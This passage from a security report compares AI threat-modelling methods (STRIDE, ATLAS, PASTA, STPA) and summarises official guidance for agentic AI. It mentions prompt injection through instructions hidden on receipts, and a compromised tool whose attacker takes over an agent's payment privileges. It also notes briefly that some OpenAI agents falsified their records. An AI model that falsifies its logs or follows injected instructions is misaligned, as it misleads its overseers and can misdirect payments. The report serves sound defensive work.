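The blog post *AI Risk Assessment via Threat Modelling* puts the steps in a sensible order: drawing the system, brainstorming threats, searching attack libraries such as ATLAS, and then ranking the results. This report's version reserves the most laborious step for the parts of the system that need it.

1. **Draw the diagram.** The company marks the trust boundaries and adds two things that its first drawing left out, the person who edits the spending rules and the provider's training data.
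2. **Elicit threats with a short aid.** The team asks PHANTOM-B's eight questions about the model, and STRIDE's six about each of the three interactions that cross a trust boundary. That makes 26 questions, about half as many as STRIDE-per-element. The team writes down its answers before anyone opens a catalogue.
3. **Check a catalogue.** Someone looks up the most worrying threats in ATLAS to see whether anybody has carried them out, and how. They then skim the other techniques for anything that fits the system but isn't on the team's list.
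4. **Use a multi-stage method on the highest-risk part.** For the expense assistant, that is the route from the receipt to the payment. The team estimates what false claims would cost, tests hostile receipts and decides which defence is worth buying. It doesn't do the same for the audit log.
5. **Repeat the tests when something changes.** A new model, a new tool or a new setting is a reason to rerun the hostile receipts and look at the diagram again.

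A team that starts with ATLAS instead will probably spend its meeting discarding entries, and may never get to the missing check before payment. It could also miss what only its own staff know. For example, an accountant may remember that the old clerk never questioned a bill marked "conference rate", but no ATLAS entry would prompt her to mention it. Infosecurity Magazine also describes a taxonomy as insufficient on its own.

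One reasonable argument for starting with the catalogue is that people can't brainstorm an attack they have never heard of. The beginners in Zürich did well when software gave them a filtered list. PHANTOM-B partly solves the problem of unfamiliar attacks by naming prompt injection at the second step. Nobody appears to have tested the two orders against each other, so the case for eliciting threats first rests on how the instruments work.

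*Machine learning principles*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), offers a compromise. Technical staff familiarise themselves with attacks from sources such as ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy. The team then builds a high-level threat model of the whole system and returns to those sources later to refine it. This takes longer, but it gives people the background knowledge they need without spending the meeting reading through the catalogue.

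### What official guidance asks for

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the fullest official advice on agents. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and CISA, one of the two US agencies, announced it on May 1 (CISA, 2026). ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European standard. The EU AI Act, unlike the others, is law, and *Article 15* sets out its cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems (European Commission).

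| Source | What it asks for | Instruments it names |
|---|---|---|
| ASD's ACSC and partners | Threat modelling before an agent goes live, and analysis of the system as a whole | ATLAS, ATT&CK, OWASP's generative AI project and its Top 10 for web applications, D3FEND, STPA |
| NCSC | A high-level threat model, which the team refines later | A baseline from OWASP, then ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and two other lists of attacks |
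| ETSI | Threat analysis, with regular reviews | None that it requires, though it lists ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange as references |
| European Commission, Article 15 | An appropriate level of cybersecurity | None |

The agent guidance mostly names catalogues. It doesn't mention STRIDE or any other short aid for eliciting threats, but it does recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a multi-stage method from safety engineering, and its security version. A team using STPA works out which commands could cause harm if the system gave them at the wrong time or failed to give them. For the expense assistant, one such command is an order to pay, if it is given before anybody has compared the hotel bill with the booking. STPA doesn't require an attacker, so it also suits agents that cause harm on their own.

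The agencies also warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models may miss attacks unique to agents. The warning was already somewhat out of date in May, because ATLAS had begun to cover agents and OWASP had a separate list for agents, which the agencies include in their further reading. But the general warning was sound, as the attack on Hugging Face showed two months later.

ETSI requires companies that follow its standard to analyse threats, and to repeat the analysis when they add or change a setting. It says that threat modelling should cover attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, which all concern training data. A company that calls a hosted model could cover all three and still overlook prompt injection, such as instructions written on a receipt, so it shouldn't treat the examples as a complete list.

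Article 15 sets an outcome and leaves the company to work out how to reach it. Where appropriate, the company must take measures against poisoning, misleading inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. High-risk systems must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their outputs. This phrase may not cover an employee who is authorised to file claims but hides an instruction in one. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies other legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on both subjects.

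A company therefore can't show that it meets Article 15 just by saying it used STRIDE or PASTA. It would need to show what it found and how it responded. The agent guidance isn't law, but National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to treat such guidance as an industry standard that could establish duties of care.

### Four situations

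A small team that calls a hosted model should do the first three steps of the combined procedure and usually stop there. ETSI gives the example of a small shop whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders. BIML's analysis would mostly describe problems that such a team can't fix. PHANTOM-B is the quickest way to find the threats, and the OWASP list is a good source of defences. If nobody on the team has worked with language models before, the team should use the OWASP list for both threats and defences, because its items explain how each attack works.

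A shop that doesn't use PASTA on its chatbot won't know what an attack would cost. This hardly matters while the chatbot can only look up orders and the shop limits each customer to their own orders. If the chatbot can also issue refunds, the shop should test the refund function thoroughly.

A company that trains its own model should start with its assets. ETSI gives the example of a software company that further trains an openly available classification model to detect fraudulent payments. The asset-centred method fits this case well, with NIST's taxonomy as the source of attacks to consider. The company has more control over its training data than over what attackers might try, and it can reuse the analysis each time it retrains the model. PHANTOM-B fits badly because it is for people who call language models, and the fraud-detection model doesn't follow written instructions.

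If a contractor labels past payments as genuine or fraudulent, the company records that he can change labels, which puts poisoning in scope. NCSC suggests dividing the data so that no labeller has access to all of it. It also cautions that researchers have tested techniques for finding poisoned examples mainly in academic settings, so the company shouldn't count on cleaning bad data afterwards. ETSI recommends recording where and when developers obtained public training data, so they can check later whether a reported attack affected it. A company that trains a language model should also use BIML's analysis.

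ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A bank that deploys agents to move money despite this advice should apply PASTA to everything the agents need to make a payment. At stage four, it should use OWASP's agent list and MAESTRO's layers to find threats, and include the agent itself among the possible attackers.

The agencies' example shows why the bank needs to look across the whole system. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, contracts and email. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. A team that assessed only the tool would have had little reason to worry about it, but a team using MAESTRO to look for threats across layers might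 connect the tool to the payments.

The bank can then use PASTA to estimate the cost of errors. Suppose an agent sends one payment in 100,000 to the wrong account, and the bank makes 2 million payments a year averaging €5,000. The agent would misdirect 20 payments a year, worth €100,000 in total, or about five times the earlier estimate of €20,000 for the full PASTA process. The bank would need about 300,000 test payments for a 95% chance of seeing even one such error, so it can't rely on testing alone. It should also cap payments and require a person to approve large ones.

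A security operations team, which watches a company's systems for attacks, should use ATT&CK and ATLAS. PHANTOM-B's prompt about over-reliance may improve a design, but an analyst can't write an alert for over-reliance. The team could start with techniques that real attackers have used and that would appear in the logs it already keeps.

It also needs the threat model from the people who built the system. For the expense assistant, one of the best alerts would be for a payment without a matching approved claim, which is too specific for any catalogue. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend comparing an agent's reports with independent system logs and denying agents write access to those logs. These measures would help with agents like OpenAI's, some of which falsified their records.

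### How much analysis is enough?

Shostack argues for methods that are "fast, cheap and good enough". Many organisations do no security analysis, so even an hour with a short list would be an improvement. Engineers have limited time and patience for security work, so they are more likely to agree to a small task. Engineers who know the system well can also find some flaws with little security expertise, which lets the experts concentrate on the difficult ones. *A busy Black Hat*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, criticises existing threat-modelling resources for favouring thoroughness over speed.

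This argument is strong for the small shop but weaker for the bank, because it depends on how many of the serious flaws are easy to find, which Shostack doesn't measure. He does accept that a bank and a falafel shop have different security needs.

For agents, ASD's ACSC and its partners argue the opposite. They say risks often arise from how components interact, so analysing them one by one is "insufficient". A team that asked PHANTOM-B's questions about a single OpenAI agent could easily have missed what hundreds of them would do together. The hours saved by a quick analysis are a poor reason to risk missing a failure that could cost millions or harm people outside the company.

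The STRIDE experiments suggest that a long analysis can still miss threats. A company with more money to spend should probably fund attack tests and a second, independent team before longer meetings.

A company should also decide how much analysis a system needs by looking at what the system can reach. The agencies write that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce. An hour with a wallet card may be enough for an expense assistant, unless its login also works on the payroll system. In that case, the company should either remove that access or analyse the assistant as carefully as it would payroll.
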